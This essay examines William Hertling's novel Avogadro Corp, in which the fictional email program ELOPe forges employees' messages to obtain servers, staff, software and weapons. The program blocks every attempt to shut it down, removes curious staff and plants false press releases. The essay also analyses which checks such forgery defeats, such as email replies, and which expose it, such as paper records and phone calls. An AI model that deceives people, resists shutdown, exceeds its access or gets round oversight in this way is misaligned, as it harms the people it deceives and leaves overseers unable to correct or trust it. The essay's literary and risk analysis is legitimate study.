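# Avogadro Corp and stories of AI that steers employees through forged messages

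## The novel and the question it raises

*Avogadro Corp: The Singularity Is Closer Than It Appears* is a techno-thriller that the American programmer William Hertling self-published in November 2011, the first of his four novels about the arrival of artificial intelligence. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. The story takes place at a large internet company whose engineers are building ELOPe, a program that rewrites emails to make the recipient more likely to agree. When the company is about to cancel the project, the lead developer, David Ryan, secretly instructs the program to make the project succeed and lets it alter the company's internal email.

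ELOPe has no body or allies, but it can read and change email. Employees control the servers, money and staff time, and none of them has agreed to help an AI. The premise therefore raises a broader question about whether an AI can gain influence when no human knowingly helps it. If not, an AI must recruit people before it can gain power, and they can refuse or tell others. Otherwise, employees' ordinary habit of doing what colleagues request by email may be enough.

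### A lunchtime argument

The idea for the novel came from a disagreement over lunch, according to Hertling's draft of a crowdfunding appeal that he never launched. He had argued that faster computers would inevitably lead to human-level AI. His friend replied that people would have to do the programming, and that they weren't smart enough to create an intelligence equal to their own, let alone a greater one. The friend challenged him to describe a scenario in which one could arise. Hertling described one that extended known programming techniques, and it became the novel.

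The objection seems to have shaped Hertling's answer. His friend's point was that no genius exists who could design a mind from scratch, so Hertling needed ordinary programmers who build something useful and get more than they intended. On his website's page for *Avogadro Corp*, he describes the book as a thriller about "the accidental creation of an artificial intelligence". If nobody in the story sets out to build an AI, nobody is in a position to take its side, at least at first, and any help the program gets has to come from people who think they are doing their jobs.

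A novel can only partly meet a challenge like the friend's request for a description. It can show that the steps fit together, but not that real employees would take them, because the novelist decides how every character answers every email.

Hertling had the idea in the spring of 2009. Ten years later, he recalled that he had no time to write until December, when a change in his employer's vacation policy let him take the whole month off, and that he finished the first draft at 11:50 on New Year's Eve. Hertling (2014) writes in *Avogadro Corp Version 2.0* that the draft was a novella of 27,000 words, that it grew to 67,000 over the next two years while he took writing classes, and that the book came out in November 2011. In a later post about his book covers, he gives the release month as December, as does Silicon Florist's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), a notice that the Portland technology blog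 ran on December 21. In 2014 he rewrote the book for a second edition, which added about 3,000 words and kept the story.

The sequels are *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), *The Last Firewall* (2013) and *The Turing Exception* (2015). Hertling tried conventional publishing for *The Last Firewall*, working with a literary agent and spending eight months on revisions. In his announcement of the book, he explained that he then decided to publish it himself, like the others, rather than leave it waiting on his computer.

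### The office behind the story

Hertling knew the kind of company he was writing about. He had been a social media and web strategist at Hewlett-Packard, and a review from the security company Palo Alto Networks also lists him as a co-founder of Tripwire, whose software detects unauthorized changes to files. His interest in communicating through computers goes back further. *William Hertling* (Danaylov, 2014), the introduction to a podcast interview, mentions that he once wired seven phone lines into an Apple computer to run a chat system.

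Hertling (2013), in *The Technology Behind A.I. Apocalypse*, calls the fictional employer "a thinly disguised Google" and puts the events of the first book in 2015, four years after publication. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), a review by the programmer John Walker, lists the similarities: Avogadro makes its money from advertising around its search engine, and it also offers email (AvoMail), online maps, office software and an operating system for phones. Both companies' names also come from large numbers, Google's from the googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros) and Avogadro's from Avogadro's number (roughly a six followed by 23 zeros). Hertling moved the headquarters to Portland, Oregon, where he lives, and gave the company 10,000 employees.

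Hertling took the novel's office habits from his own working life. In an article on the technology in his novels, Hertling (2013) writes that from 2003 to 2011 everyone he dealt with in his corporation was somewhere else. They exchanged email every day and spoke by phone once a week. Many decisions arrived by email. A meeting might discuss one later, but the staff worked within whatever a manager had announced. Going through the ingredients of the books, he labels making decisions by email "Real" and software that optimizes language for persuasion "Made Up".

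### Forgery, deception and checks

A **forged message** is one that someone or something has written or altered in a person's name without that person's knowledge. If ELOPe proposes a warmer opening line and the sender accepts it before sending, the message is not forged, however much the software contributed. But the message is forged if ELOPe adds the same line after the sender has pressed send, even if every word is true and the sender would have been glad of the help. After Ryan's hidden change, ELOPe forges messages in this sense, because it alters the words secretly instead of suggesting them. A lie that a manager types herself is not a forged message, and neither is an email that an AI sends under its own name.

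**Social engineering** means getting access, money or work by deceiving people rather than breaking into machines. For example, a caller might pretend to be from the IT department and ask for a password. Forged messages work well because they exploit the trust people already have in the apparent sender. An employee who would question a stranger's request will often comply if it seems to come from the boss.

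An **outside check** confirms a request through a channel that the sender does not control, such as a phone call or a paper record. Replying to a suspicious email is not an outside check if the program that forged the email also handles the replies, because it will read the question and can write the answer.

Hertling's article gives an example that combines all of this in one office. When a manager is about to go on vacation, ELOPe writes to one of her colleagues in her name, explains a decision she has supposedly made, and asks him to handle any questions about it. Everyone else receives an email that announces the decision and names him as the person to ask. Hertling thought it very persuasive to combine an official announcement with a real person who could answer questions about it.

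The forged email works because the obvious way to check it leads to someone else it has deceived. An employee who finds the decision odd will probably go to the contact person's desk and ask about it. The contact person knows about the decision only from the forged email, so he can only repeat it in good faith. His answer seems like independent confirmation because the program can't control a conversation between two people in a room. A useful check would have to reach the manager herself or a record the program could not have tampered with. Her vacation makes reaching her awkward, and few people will call her there to ask whether she meant what she wrote.

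How often such checks happen depends on the company. Some Google employees who had read the novel told Hertling that their culture was very different, and that they worked in one central place and did much more in face-to-face meetings. There, someone might expose a forged decision without suspecting it, by mentioning it to the manager in the corridor. In a firm like Hertling's, the nearest equivalent was the weekly phone call, so employees could spend several days acting on a false instruction before the next call.

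### Who knows what

The contact person in the vacation example is an **unwitting helper**, someone who does what an AI is steering them to do without knowing that an AI is behind the request. He isn't lying, and it would be harsh to call him careless. But suppose he discovers, before the emails go out, that the program is writing in managers' names to get its way, and he still agrees to act as contact person, perhaps because the decision favors his department. Even if he says the same words to his colleagues, he is now a **knowing collaborator**, someone who helps an AI gain influence and knows it.

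The unwitting helper and the knowing collaborator look alike from the outside, so it is risky to infer what people knew from what they did. The unwitting helper will most likely correct the problem at once if he learns the truth. The collaborator already knows it, so a phone call to the manager threatens the scheme only if someone else makes it.

An employee may know that software polishes everybody's email without knowing that software originated a particular request. She thinks that a colleague wants something and had help with the phrasing. If no colleague wants it, she is an unwitting helper, even though she knows that software edits email.

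Many people would fall somewhere between the two, such as the employee who suspects something and says nothing. He notices that the manager never writes like that, or that a run of decisions has favored the same project, but he lets it pass because he is busy or afraid of looking foolish. He is still an unwitting helper by the definition, because he does not know. But his silence removes the check he was best placed to make, and an AI that succeeds through people like him has depended on their preferring not to find out. His case is therefore weaker evidence for influence without knowing help than one in which nobody suspected anything. It also matters what he suspects, since he may have a scheming rival or an outside fraudster in mind and never think of a machine.

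Another case is the employee who helps unwittingly at first, then discovers that an AI has been writing to her and carries on, either because she is embarrassed at having been fooled or because she has come to like the results. From then on she is a knowing collaborator, provided she understands what her help is for, though her earlier help remains unwitting. The order of events matters because an AI might make its first gains without any knowing help and still need some to keep them.

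Ryan is harder to classify. He knowingly sets up ELOPe to alter his colleagues' mail, but he wants to rescue his project and does not think he is giving an AI influence of its own. On a strict reading, he does not knowingly collaborate with an AI. Still, he gives the program its goal and free access to the company's mail. The premise is therefore narrower than it first appears, since Ryan knowingly starts the deception even though nobody knowingly helps an AI gain power. A skeptic could fairly say that he gave the decisive help then, before the first forged message went out.

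### Four questions

The same four questions can be put to any case of this sort, invented or real:

1. Who did the message claim to come from?
2. What did it ask for?
3. What did the recipient know?
4. What check could have stopped it?

In the vacation example, the message appears to come from a manager with the authority to make the decision, and it is persuasive mostly because of that authority. If a message openly comes from an AI, forgery can't explain why people complied, so there must be another reason.

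The contact person only has to answer a few questions for a week or so. He might call to verify a demand for a large payment, but few people verify a favor this small. This is one reason to look at requests together as well as individually, because a program that asks many people for small things could end up with something large that no one person would have granted.

When the recipient acted, he knew only what the email told him. An account of what he knew has to leave out anything he worked out a month later, however obvious it then seemed.

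The contact person could expose the forgery by calling the manager, but the vacation makes him less likely to do so. He has an email in her name, a modest task that he can do and no reason to disturb her, so he does not call.

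## How the program gets its way in Avogadro Corp

This section gives away the ending. ELOPe starts as an unreleased feature of Avogadro's email service and ends up with its own weapons and influence over government policy. Almost everyone who helps it thinks they are dealing with a colleague.

### Learning which words work on whom

The name is short for Email Language Optimization Project. Walker's Fourmilab review describes the feature as a step beyond spelling and grammar checkers. While a user writes an email, it suggests wording more likely to get the response he wants from that particular recipient. It can do this because AvoMail carries everyone's correspondence. A salesman writing to a buyer knows only how she has answered him, but the program can also look at how she has answered other people. If she tends to approve short requests that state a price and ignore long friendly ones,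 it can suggest that he drop the small talk and put the price first.

Hertling quotes an analysis of what such a program would need by Jacob Perkins, the chief technology officer of Weotta. Perkins divided the job into topic analysis (finding out what an email is about), outcome analysis (finding out which past emails on that topic got the best responses, and what wording they shared) and language generation. Ready-made libraries already existed for topic analysis and language generation. Outcome analysis was much harder because the software would have to learn which wording led to success and which to failure. Perkins could see no way to do that well without having people check huge numbers of examples by hand.

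Perkins also thought that no single model of persuasive language could work for everybody, because people differ in their likes and biases. The program would have to group recipients who respond alike on a given topic. With N topics and an average of M groups per topic, it would need N × M language models. For example, 1,000 topics with 50 groups each would require 50,000 models. Perkins pointed out that ELOPe therefore needs an enormous amount of computing power, which is one of the main elements of the plot.

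During a small trial inside the company in the novel, ELOPe's changes make messages substantially more persuasive, even to members of the ELOPe team who know that software has improved the text. Within the story, then, Avogadro could not protect its staff just by telling them that software edits their mail. Hertling invented the trial result, so it isn't evidence about real readers.

### The two-week ultimatum

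Ryan presents ELOPe to Avogadro's executives, who like it, but he does not tell them that it needs thousands of times more servers than any other project. He is therefore the first to mislead the company about ELOPe, before the program has altered any emails.

The trial runs on the same machines that serve Avogadro's customers, according to Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*. Gary Mitchell, the vice president in charge of Communication Products, needs spare capacity on those machines to keep AvoMail running without interruption, and ELOPe is using it up. He gives the team two weeks to reduce the load or lose the servers. (Hertling, in the synopsis he wrote before publication, gives the ultimatum to a vice president of operations instead, but Howitt and Walker both put the head of Communication Products in that role.)

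Mitchell's complaint is reasonable, and he has no grudge against the idea itself. Sean Leonov, one of the company's founders, wants the project to succeed. This division among the executives later helps ELOPe, because an email favoring the project is plausible when at least one powerful person at Avogadro really does favor it.

Ryan has two reasons to avoid losing the servers. The loss would effectively end ELOPe, and it would probably also expose how much he had concealed.

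### Ryan's directive

A few days before the deadline, the team clearly can't make the program efficient enough. Ryan stays up late and changes the software, giving it the goal of maximizing the project's success. He also has it filter the company's email and secretly modify any message that mentions ELOPe. From then on, the program forges messages instead of suggesting wording.

Suppose an engineer writes to Mitchell that ELOPe has used far more capacity than agreed and should be off the servers by Friday. The program might instead deliver a message in which the engineer admits that ELOPe is using a lot of capacity, but says the trial is going well and suggests finding room for it. Mitchell would think the engineer had changed his mind, and the engineer would have no reason to check what Mitchell received.

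The filter also helps explain how a program that struggles with even a small trial could suddenly handle the whole company's mail. Searching messages for a single word takes very little computing power, and only the few that mention ELOPe need rewriting, which takes much more. So the program could both examine all of Avogadro's internal email, as Walker describes, and alter the messages that mention the project, as Hertling describes.

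Ryan wants to get past a deadline, but he gives the program a goal without a limit. A project can always be more successful with more servers and fewer critics, and it can't succeed if somebody shuts it down. So a program that pursued this goal competently would resist being shut down even if it didn't fear death or know that it existed.

Reviewers disagree about how much of this comes from Ryan. Howitt leaves out the directive and says ELOPe becomes aware of a threat to its existence and starts to manipulate the staff. Heinke (2024), in *Avogadro Corp. (2011)*, describes a program that modifies its own code until it becomes sentient, and whose main goal is to have people adopt its suggestions. Barbara Cothern, in the Portland Book Review, mentions only a slight tweak to buy time. Hertling's own synopsis says Ryan writes the directive, as does the description that the bookseller Powell's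 carries, and the author should be the more reliable source on his own plot. In his version, a person gives the program its aim, rather than the program coming up with it as Heinke's account implies.

Whether ELOPe is conscious is less important, because its early forgeries would work equally well either way. Walker leaves the question open and compares the program to IBM's Watson, noting that Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* even though almost nobody thinks it is conscious.

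### What the forged emails bring in

ELOPe first gets servers, 5,000 of them according to Walker, all diverted from other divisions of the company. The people who release the machines know that ELOPe will get them, and may even think this is a good use of them, but they are wrong about who argued for it. According to the Powell's description, Ryan and his team are thrilled at first with the extra servers and programmers. Most of the team is also mistaken, presumably thinking that the executives have come around. Ryan has reason to know better, since he wrote the code that was supposed to bring this about.

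Experts in high-performance computing, who make software run fast on large groups of machines, then join the project to optimize its code. They understand the work and do it honestly, but they don't know that a program arranged their assignment. The more efficient code lets the same servers rewrite more mail, which eases the shortage that nearly ended the project.

ELOPe also orders new software. Wayland (2012), who reviewed the novel for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, describes applications that connect other systems to the program by email. Hertling's article includes an email-to-web bridge, which lets a user work with web pages by sending and receiving messages. He labels it "Real" and mentions one, www4mail, that seems to have been working since 1998. If such a bridge can also fill in forms, a program limited to email could use it to place an order or change a record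 on any system with a web page. The developers who build the software for ELOPe think they are meeting an ordinary request from elsewhere in the company, and a developer rarely has cause to check who the customer is. The software may be the most valuable thing ELOPe gets from anyone, because it lets the program do for itself some of what it previously had to persuade people to do.

In the Powell's description, the program redirects corporate funds and reassigns personnel, and Hertling adds on his website that it fires employees. Someone in finance or human resources has to carry out each of these instructions, believing that a manager with the right authority gave it. ELOPe also deceives the employees it fires, who leave believing that the company wanted them gone. Howitt notes that the program also brings in more revenue to pay for the computing power it needs. Executives who see revenue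 rising have less reason to ask where an unusual decision came from.

The weapons are for Avogadro's floating data centers, which Hertling based on Google's 2007 patent filing for a data center on a barge. Walker mentions major upgrades to the barges that make no obvious sense. In Wayland's summary, someone receives requests to arm an offshore data center with remote-controlled weapons, and in Howitt's, robots guard the program's hardware. Hertling had in mind something like the Foster-Miller Talon, an armed robot on tracks, for the decks, and he compares the underwater patrol robots to the Gavia, an existing underwater vehicle. He mentions piracy as a real problem for data centers at sea, so a forged request could cite it as the reason for the weapons. The people who approve the purchases probably think they are protecting company property and don't realize whom the robots might be used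 against.

Finally, ELOPe deceives people outside Avogadro. Howitt describes fake press releases that manipulate other companies and entire countries. These are riskier than forged private emails, because a company can see a press release in its own name and deny it, whereas the supposed author of a private email may never see it. In his synopsis, Hertling mentions background news stories that hint at the program's growing influence, including over government policy, but he doesn't explain how it avoids such denials.

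### Getting people out of the way

The program uses the same methods to protect itself from anyone who becomes curious. Walker writes that people who look too closely at the project lose access to their accounts or go off on wild goose chases, "or worse". ELOPe could lock out an employee by forging one email telling the IT department that the employee had left. The administrator who closed the account would think the request was routine, and the employee would probably think it was a mistake. Cothern writes that the program commits murder. Wayland, more cautiously, describes it as apparently willing to kill in what it takes to be self-defense.

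Mike Williams, the project's chief architect, could help Ryan undo the changes, so ELOPe sends him to Wisconsin on a false errand just when Ryan needs him. This gives the program some time, but once Williams arrives, he can see that the reason for the trip was false. In Hertling's synopsis, the errand makes him realize that something is wrong.

Ryan eventually decides to remove his code and finds that he can't. Wayland is the only reviewer who mentions this, and he is not entirely reliable on details, since he calls Avogadro a start-up while the others describe a giant. But the episode fits Hertling's statement that ELOPe anticipates and blocks every attempt to shut it down. Wayland doesn't explain what stops Ryan. ELOPe could have locked him out of the servers by forging an email to the IT department, and it could intercept any email he sends to get his access back. If Heinke is right that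 the program rewrites itself, the lines Ryan added may no longer matter, but rewriting itself would take much more ability than forging an email.

### Why replies fail and paper works

A purchasing clerk surprised by an email in which Mitchell approves a large order for ELOPe might reply to ask whether Mitchell meant it. ELOPe handles the reply too, so it can withhold the question and write a reassuring answer in Mitchell's name. It can also send Mitchell a harmless question instead, then alter the answer to fit what the clerk asked. Copying in a third person doesn't help, because that copy goes through the same system. Checking by email, as a careful employee would, therefore leaves the clerk more confident in a false order.

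Digital signatures would expose the changes if Avogadro's employees used them routinely and the program had no access to the keys that create them. The sender's computer calculates a code from the text of the message, and the code no longer matches if anyone alters the text on the way.

A phone call to Mitchell would be simpler. Walker describes a takeover carried out purely through an email service, in which case the program would not detect the call. But Howitt writes that ELOPe reads personal chat messages and listens to private phone conversations. If so, it would detect the clerk's suspicion and could try to get him out of the way. The call would still expose the forgery, though, because listening to a call wouldn't let the program change what the clerk hears.

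Gene Keyes, an old auditor who distrusts computers and uses only paper records, is the employee who uncovers the scheme. Avogadro closes for two weeks over the holidays, so the colleagues who might have compared their stories in person are away. Keyes stays and works alone among piles of printouts, which he keeps because "Paper doesn't change." He finds one discrepancy after another and collects the evidence for senior management.

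If ELOPe moves money out of a department's budget and adjusts the electronic records to match, everything on the screen will be consistent. A copy of the budget printed earlier will still show the old amount, because the program can't alter a printout.

Paper records let Keyes catch changes that ELOPe made after the printing, or two records that should agree and don't, but an order that was already forged when he printed it will look normal. His job probably helps him as much as the paper does. As an auditor, he sees transactions from many departments, while a manager sees only the request in her inbox, which may look sensible. Hertling writes that the oddities Keyes finds "all point in the same direction". The evidence must also reach the executives on paper or in person, because ELOPe would read an emailed report before they did.

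Even so, Keyes can't fix the problem he finds. By the time he joins Ryan and Williams, ELOPe has its servers and can defend itself, and identifying the false orders doesn't reverse what they have already done.

### What email could achieve by itself

Some of these steps need only well-written messages and control of the mail system. Avogadro's staff routinely move servers between projects, assign specialists, build internal tools and close accounts, so ELOPe only has to make its requests look like the others. A dishonest administrator with the same access could do much of this today, and Howitt writes that most security professionals have seen all of the book's techniques at work.

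Control of the mail system still gives ELOPe a lot of power. An ordinary employee can send messages from one account, but ELOPe can read and alter everyone's messages, because Ryan could put his changes into a live system without review. Circumstances also happen to favor the program, since the holiday keeps people apart, a founder supports the project, and the company makes many of its decisions by email.

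The program needs much more luck to get its weapons. It can start the purchase of an armed robot by email, but a supplier still has to agree to sell a weapon to an internet company, lawyers have to review the contract, and a crew has to deliver the robot to a barge and install it. Any of these people could call to check the order, and some could get into serious legal trouble if it turned out to be false. A clerk would also probably tell someone about buying armed robots for an email company, which is more memorable than transferring servers. The scheme works only if none of these conversations reaches an executive who knows he never approved the order.

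The novel's biggest invention is ELOPe's sudden competence at everything besides persuasive wording. Ryan's directive covers messages that mention the project. To order weapons or send Williams to Wisconsin, the program has to write new messages about subjects nobody had raised. It also has to work out that Williams is a threat and choose the right moment to remove him. Learning which phrases persuade which manager would not teach software to do any of this, let alone to bring about a peace agreement.

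A company's email archive records how people have ordered equipment, arranged trips and outmaneuvered rivals, so a program that imitated the successful ones might pick up their tactics along with their wording. This could explain how the program gets servers, since the archive must contain hundreds of requests for them. It explains the Wisconsin errand less well, because that errand depends on what Ryan is about to do and on who could help him.

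Without the weapons and the sudden competence, the story would be much smaller. ELOPe would use forged emails to get servers and staff that Mitchell never meant to give it, and the project would continue past its deadline, perhaps until Keyes finished his audit. ELOPe would still have gained from the work of people who didn't know what they were helping.

### Who knew, at the start and at the end

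Ryan's guilt changes as the story goes on. He intends to deceive his colleagues when he writes the directive. Later, he has every reason to suspect that his code obtained the new servers, but he keeps quiet because explaining would mean admitting to the hidden code and everything else he had concealed from the executives. His silence protects ELOPe when it is weakest and he could presumably still delete his changes. He doesn't learn about the new software or the weapons until much later, when he is already trying to stop the program.

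Once Ryan, Williams and Keyes understand what they are dealing with, they take increasingly drastic steps to shut ELOPe down, but it blocks every one. As they prepare for a last attempt, Williams notices from the news that the program seems to be fostering peace agreements and stabilizing financial markets. Hertling ends his synopsis by asking whether they should even try to win.

Williams has reason to be careful with this evidence, because it reaches him through the news, where ELOPe has been planting false press releases. He could confirm that two countries had signed a treaty, but it would be much harder to establish that ELOPe was responsible, or to find out what else it had done that no newspaper reported. If he decides to leave ELOPe running, it may have steered him to that choice by supplying his reasons, but he would still be a knowing collaborator.

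The sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse*, shows the results of the decision ten years later. In his Fourmilab review, Walker describes ELOPe as a largely benign influence whose existence is still a closely guarded secret. Avogadro has turned it into a separate company, which Williams runs, and ELOPe operates its own data centers. Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States, "doubtless with the help of ELOPe", Walker writes. According to Wayland, Williams now works closely with the program, which has the personality of a very clever teenager or young adult. ELOPe has a plane and attacks a data center in Chicago during a war with other AIs. Mal Warwick, who reviews books on his own website, reports that ELOPe saves humanity in the end.

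ELOPe's lasting position therefore depends partly on people who know about it. Williams can deal with others in his own name, so the program doesn't have to impersonate someone every time it needs a human. His silence may matter more, since he could expose the program by telling a journalist. Most other people still don't know about ELOPe. If Walker is right about the election, they include millions of voters who had no idea that an AI was helping their candidate.

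ELOPe might have survived without Williams, whose help may only have made its survival easier. By the time he began to have doubts, it had already spread beyond Avogadro's servers and defeated every attempt to shut it down. But not everyone in the novel who learns about ELOPe keeps fighting it, so we can't tell whether a program that gained its power through unwitting helpers could have kept it without a willing one.

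## How readers received the novel

Most of the people who wrote about *Avogadro Corp* worked in technology, partly because Hertling, by his own account, sent copies to programmers, chief technology officers and venture capitalists instead of the usual science fiction reviewers. These readers knew how a company like Avogadro runs, so their opinion of its gullible employees is useful. They were also likely to enjoy a thriller about people like themselves, and some knew the author.

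### Endorsements, awards and sales

The venture capitalist Brad Feld, who co-founded the startup program TechStars, probably did more than anyone to publicize the novel. He used to give a talk with a slide titled "Science Fiction Is Becoming Science Fact", and he once digressed from it to tell the audience about the novel, which he had just read on the advice of several friends. He liked that it looked only about five years ahead. In a review of the sequel, he called Hertling and the thriller writer Daniel Suarez geniuses at "near-term science fiction" and required reading for entrepreneurs. He also published a guest post by Hertling on his blog and called himself a huge fan in the introduction. One reader commented on Hertling's blog that they had bought the book and its sequel after "Brad" mentioned the book a couple of times, and that they loved both.

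The endorsements on Hertling's page for the novel begin with a shortened version of Feld's praise, in which Feld calls it a book "every single person needs to read". The novelist Ramez Naam calls it "very, very real" there, and reasons that an AI singularity may be close because self-driving cars and AI stock traders are becoming real. Neither example involves deceiving colleagues, so Naam is vouching for the general pace of AI and not for the email scheme. Gene Kim, who wrote *The Phoenix Project*, a novel about a corporate IT department, addresses that scheme more directly, as he was alarmed that something as innocuous as email could subvert a whole organization.

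These endorsements may well be sincere, but an author prints the ones that help to sell the book, so a reader who found the plot silly would not be quoted. Kim also co-founded Tripwire, the security company where Hertling had worked, and Naam has appeared on a panel with him.

The novel won two awards for independent and self-published books, so it didn't compete with books from the big publishers. The magazine Foreword Reviews gave it the 2011 gold award for adult science fiction, and Hertling described hearing the news in *Wow, I went camping for five days. In that time*. The novel also won the science fiction prize at the DIY Book Festival for 2011–2012.

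Sales figures are harder to find. According to Hertling's speaker biography for a 2013 event in Austin, his books had been among Amazon's top five bestselling technothrillers, but a book can hold such a rank for only a few hours. Hertling also seems to credit the novel with enabling him to buy his home, which is better evidence that it found buyers.

### Readers concerned with AI risk

Although the novel describes an AI takeover step by step, it doesn't seem to have a following among people who worry about one. There appears to be no sustained discussion of it on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, or on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members debate which of the world's problems most deserve money and effort.

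In 2015, Danaylov interviewed Hertling for 70 minutes on a podcast for futurists about his fourth novel, *The Turing Exception*. Danaylov had read all four novels and found their scenarios logically compelling. They discussed a kill switch for the internet and the effect of reading *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's 2013 book about the dangers of AI, as well as self-publishing and personal development.

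Brian Barnett, a research assistant at the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, reviewed the whole series for the institute's journal. In the institute's *Book Review*, he uses the novels to raise questions about democracy, law and the control of complex systems, but he doesn't examine how anyone might have stopped ELOPe.

The lack of interest may have little to do with the book's merits. Hertling published it himself and promoted it to startup founders, so it may not have reached the people who were arguing about AI risk in 2011. The reviews come mostly from people who know offices, software and fraud, and contain almost no argument from people who had spent years thinking about how a machine might escape control.

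### Which parts reviewers believed

John Walker, who co-founded and once ran the software company Autodesk, was the most impressed by the central idea. In his Fourmilab review, he writes that many stories have shown an AI taking over society, but that imagining one doing it purely through an email service was "beyond clever", and making this seem plausible was masterful. He also thought Hertling got the feel of working in a high-tech company just right. The two judgments are connected, because the AI's scheme depends on how people in such a company treat a request from a colleague.

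Scott Howitt's review is more useful on the deception. He wrote it for the Cybersecurity Canon, a project that picks out the best books on computer security. Howitt most enjoyed that Hertling skips the inner workings of ELOPe's self-awareness and explores "how little effort it would take to fool humans". He recognized every technique in the book as ordinary social engineering.

Even so, he did not recommend the novel for the hall of fame. He called it excellent, thought it got the security details right, and bought the sequel as soon as he finished. He did not explain his verdict, but the reason may lie in his praise. If most security professionals have already seen all of ELOPe's tricks, the book can entertain them without teaching them much about their work.

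Howitt's recognition of the tricks is the best support any reviewer gives the plot, because it rests on real attacks. But human fraudsters carried out those attacks, and they could improvise when a victim asked an awkward question. Howitt's recognition doesn't show that software could do the same, and a security expert in 2019 had little experience from which to judge that.

He does try to close the gap by arguing that many of the novel's predictions have come true. His examples are IBM's Watson winning *Jeopardy!*, a program from Google's DeepMind beating the Go champion Fan Hui, and Google Duplex, which books restaurant tables by phone in a voice hard to tell from a person's. Watson won nine months before the novel came out, so Hertling can't have predicted it, and playing Go has nothing to do with deceiving employees. Duplex is a better example, because a restaurant worker who took one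 of its early calls might not have known she was talking to a machine. But Duplex was booking the table for a real customer and gained nothing for itself.

Erik Wecks, who reviewed the novel for *Wired* in September 2012, praised the account of how the AI comes to exist but thought it got weapons too easily. Howitt did not share this objection. He lists the robots that guard ELOPe's hardware right after the extra servers and the new software, as if ELOPe could talk employees into all of them in much the same way.

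Wecks is more convincing in this disagreement. A familiar fraud technique can still fail if the request is strange enough, and few security professionals have probably seen anyone trick an employee into buying an armed robot. Howitt's experience therefore makes the diverted servers much easier to believe than the weapons.

Barnett was struck by how well ELOPe reads people. He writes that it often understands their motives better than their closest friends do and appeals to their pride as well as their logic. He thinks Hertling shows that software with the right data could model and predict human behavior very well. A novel can't show that this is possible, and Perkins's analysis suggests it would be hard.

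The general-interest reviewers were more easily satisfied, or less interested in the question. Warwick gave the book four out of five and considered it largely "grounded in fact", mainly because Avogadro resembles Google and Hertling had worked in the industry. The resemblance makes the setting believable, but it doesn't show that the program is possible. The Cult of Me's *Book Review* (2015) was less enthusiastic, and rated the novel decent rather than outstanding because one aspect needed more development.

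Wayland thought the first two novels both treat AI as inevitable, since once enough computers are in a network, sooner or later "something will click". This fits Hertling's side of the lunchtime argument about faster computers, but it fits the plot less well, because Wayland himself calls Ryan's code the spark.

### Whether ELOPe is benign

Readers disagreed most about how menacing ELOPe is. Wayland found it "fairly benign", even though it arms itself and seems willing to kill, and he notes that peace and stability appear to increase once it spreads beyond Avogadro. In an endorsement, the horror writer Shawn Chesser called HAL a kitten by comparison. HAL is the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that murders most of a spaceship's crew.

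Part of the gap comes from what each reader had in mind. Chesser presumably wanted to sell a thriller. Wayland was reviewing the novel together with *A.I. Apocalypse*, whose AIs set out to destroy or dominate one another and quickly come to see humans as a threat. ELOPe looks restrained next to them. Wayland calls it benign in the same sentence that describes the others as the opposite, and he might have chosen a harsher word if he had read only the first book.

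Most of the other reviewers read the novel as a warning, some more firmly than others. Warwick calls it disturbing and a cautionary tale about the perils and promise of AI, but he doesn't reveal which side Hertling takes. Howitt asks why anyone would assume that a highly advanced AI would serve us. He doesn't mention the peace agreements, and in his account the program exploits corporate greed and human frailty to the end.

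The novel can be read hopefully because ELOPe has no grudge against anyone. It harms people who threaten it, but otherwise the world seems rather better off than before. Someone who judged ELOPe only by its results, and believed the news reports about them, could reasonably prefer a world with ELOPe.

Barnett's review contains the best reason to hesitate over the hopeful reading of the novel, although he doesn't use it that way. He writes that ELOPe concludes that a symbiotic relationship with humans is the best way to ensure its own success. If so, it treats people well because it needs technicians to repair its servers and a functioning economy to pay for them, and a war would threaten both. Robots that could do the repairs would remove some of that need, and nothing in Ryan's directive would then require the program to keep treating people well. The hopeful reading therefore depends on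 an arrangement that people don't know about and that ELOPe could end.

Good results also might not excuse the method. If ELOPe fires an employee with a forged email, a peace treaty on another continent doesn't give her back her job. She couldn't have objected, either, because she didn't know she was being deceived. Wayland's "fairly" allows for some of this, but he mentions the weapons and the killing, not the everyday deception that made them possible.

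Hertling's own opinions suggest, but don't prove, that he would not call ELOPe harmless. In early 2012, he wrote that people should think about strong AI, or human-level machine intelligence, the way they think about climate change and water shortages, and that it would be a certainty by 2052. In a later post about AI risk, he wrote that the idea of robots killing all of humanity was hardly worth discussing next to likelier dangers, and proposed asking instead whether future AI puts us at risk of "death, manipulation, or other harm". He lists manipulation as a harm in its own right, and ELOPe manipulates people even on the most favorable reading of the book.

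Feld is more cheerful about machines in general. In a post about one of Suarez's novels, he said he was optimistic about them and joked that they have already taken over and are waiting patiently for us to catch up. He wasn't talking about ELOPe, so he doesn't belong on Wayland's side of this argument, but people who shared his attitude would be much less likely to harm an AI they discovered.

Wayland's reaction shows how an AI that began with unwitting helpers could find knowing collaborators without having to look for them. He knew about the forgeries, the weapons and the apparent willingness to kill, and he still asked whether the characters should even try to stop it. He had nothing at stake, and someone whose colleague had died might answer differently. But if a reader can know all this and still be half in favor of the program, some people in a real company might be too.

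## Other stories in which a machine works through messages

For almost forty years before *Avogadro Corp*, novelists had been writing about machines that get their way by talking or writing to people. (The summaries below give away several endings.) These machines differ most in what they hide. Suppose a program wants a warehouse full of servers. It hides its **existence** if the orders go out among thousands of others and nobody thinks anyone in particular is behind them. It hides its **identity** if the supplier knows somebody wants the servers, and perhaps corresponds with him at length, but takes him for a human. It hides only its **purpose** if it asks for the servers openly, as a program, but doesn't say why it wants them.

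The difference affects how people might try to stop the machine. If they don't know that anyone is acting, they won't look for a culprit, and if they think the program is a man, they will look for a human one. People who know they are dealing with a machine can at least ask what it wants and treat its answer with suspicion.

In David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), the company knows it is dealing with a machine. HARLIE is an artificial intelligence that faces being switched off and tries to influence the company's managers to prevent this. A psychologist, David Auberson, has the job of guiding it from childhood to adulthood, so he talks to it constantly. Much of the book is about whether HARLIE counts as human, a question that could hardly come up if everyone already thought it was.

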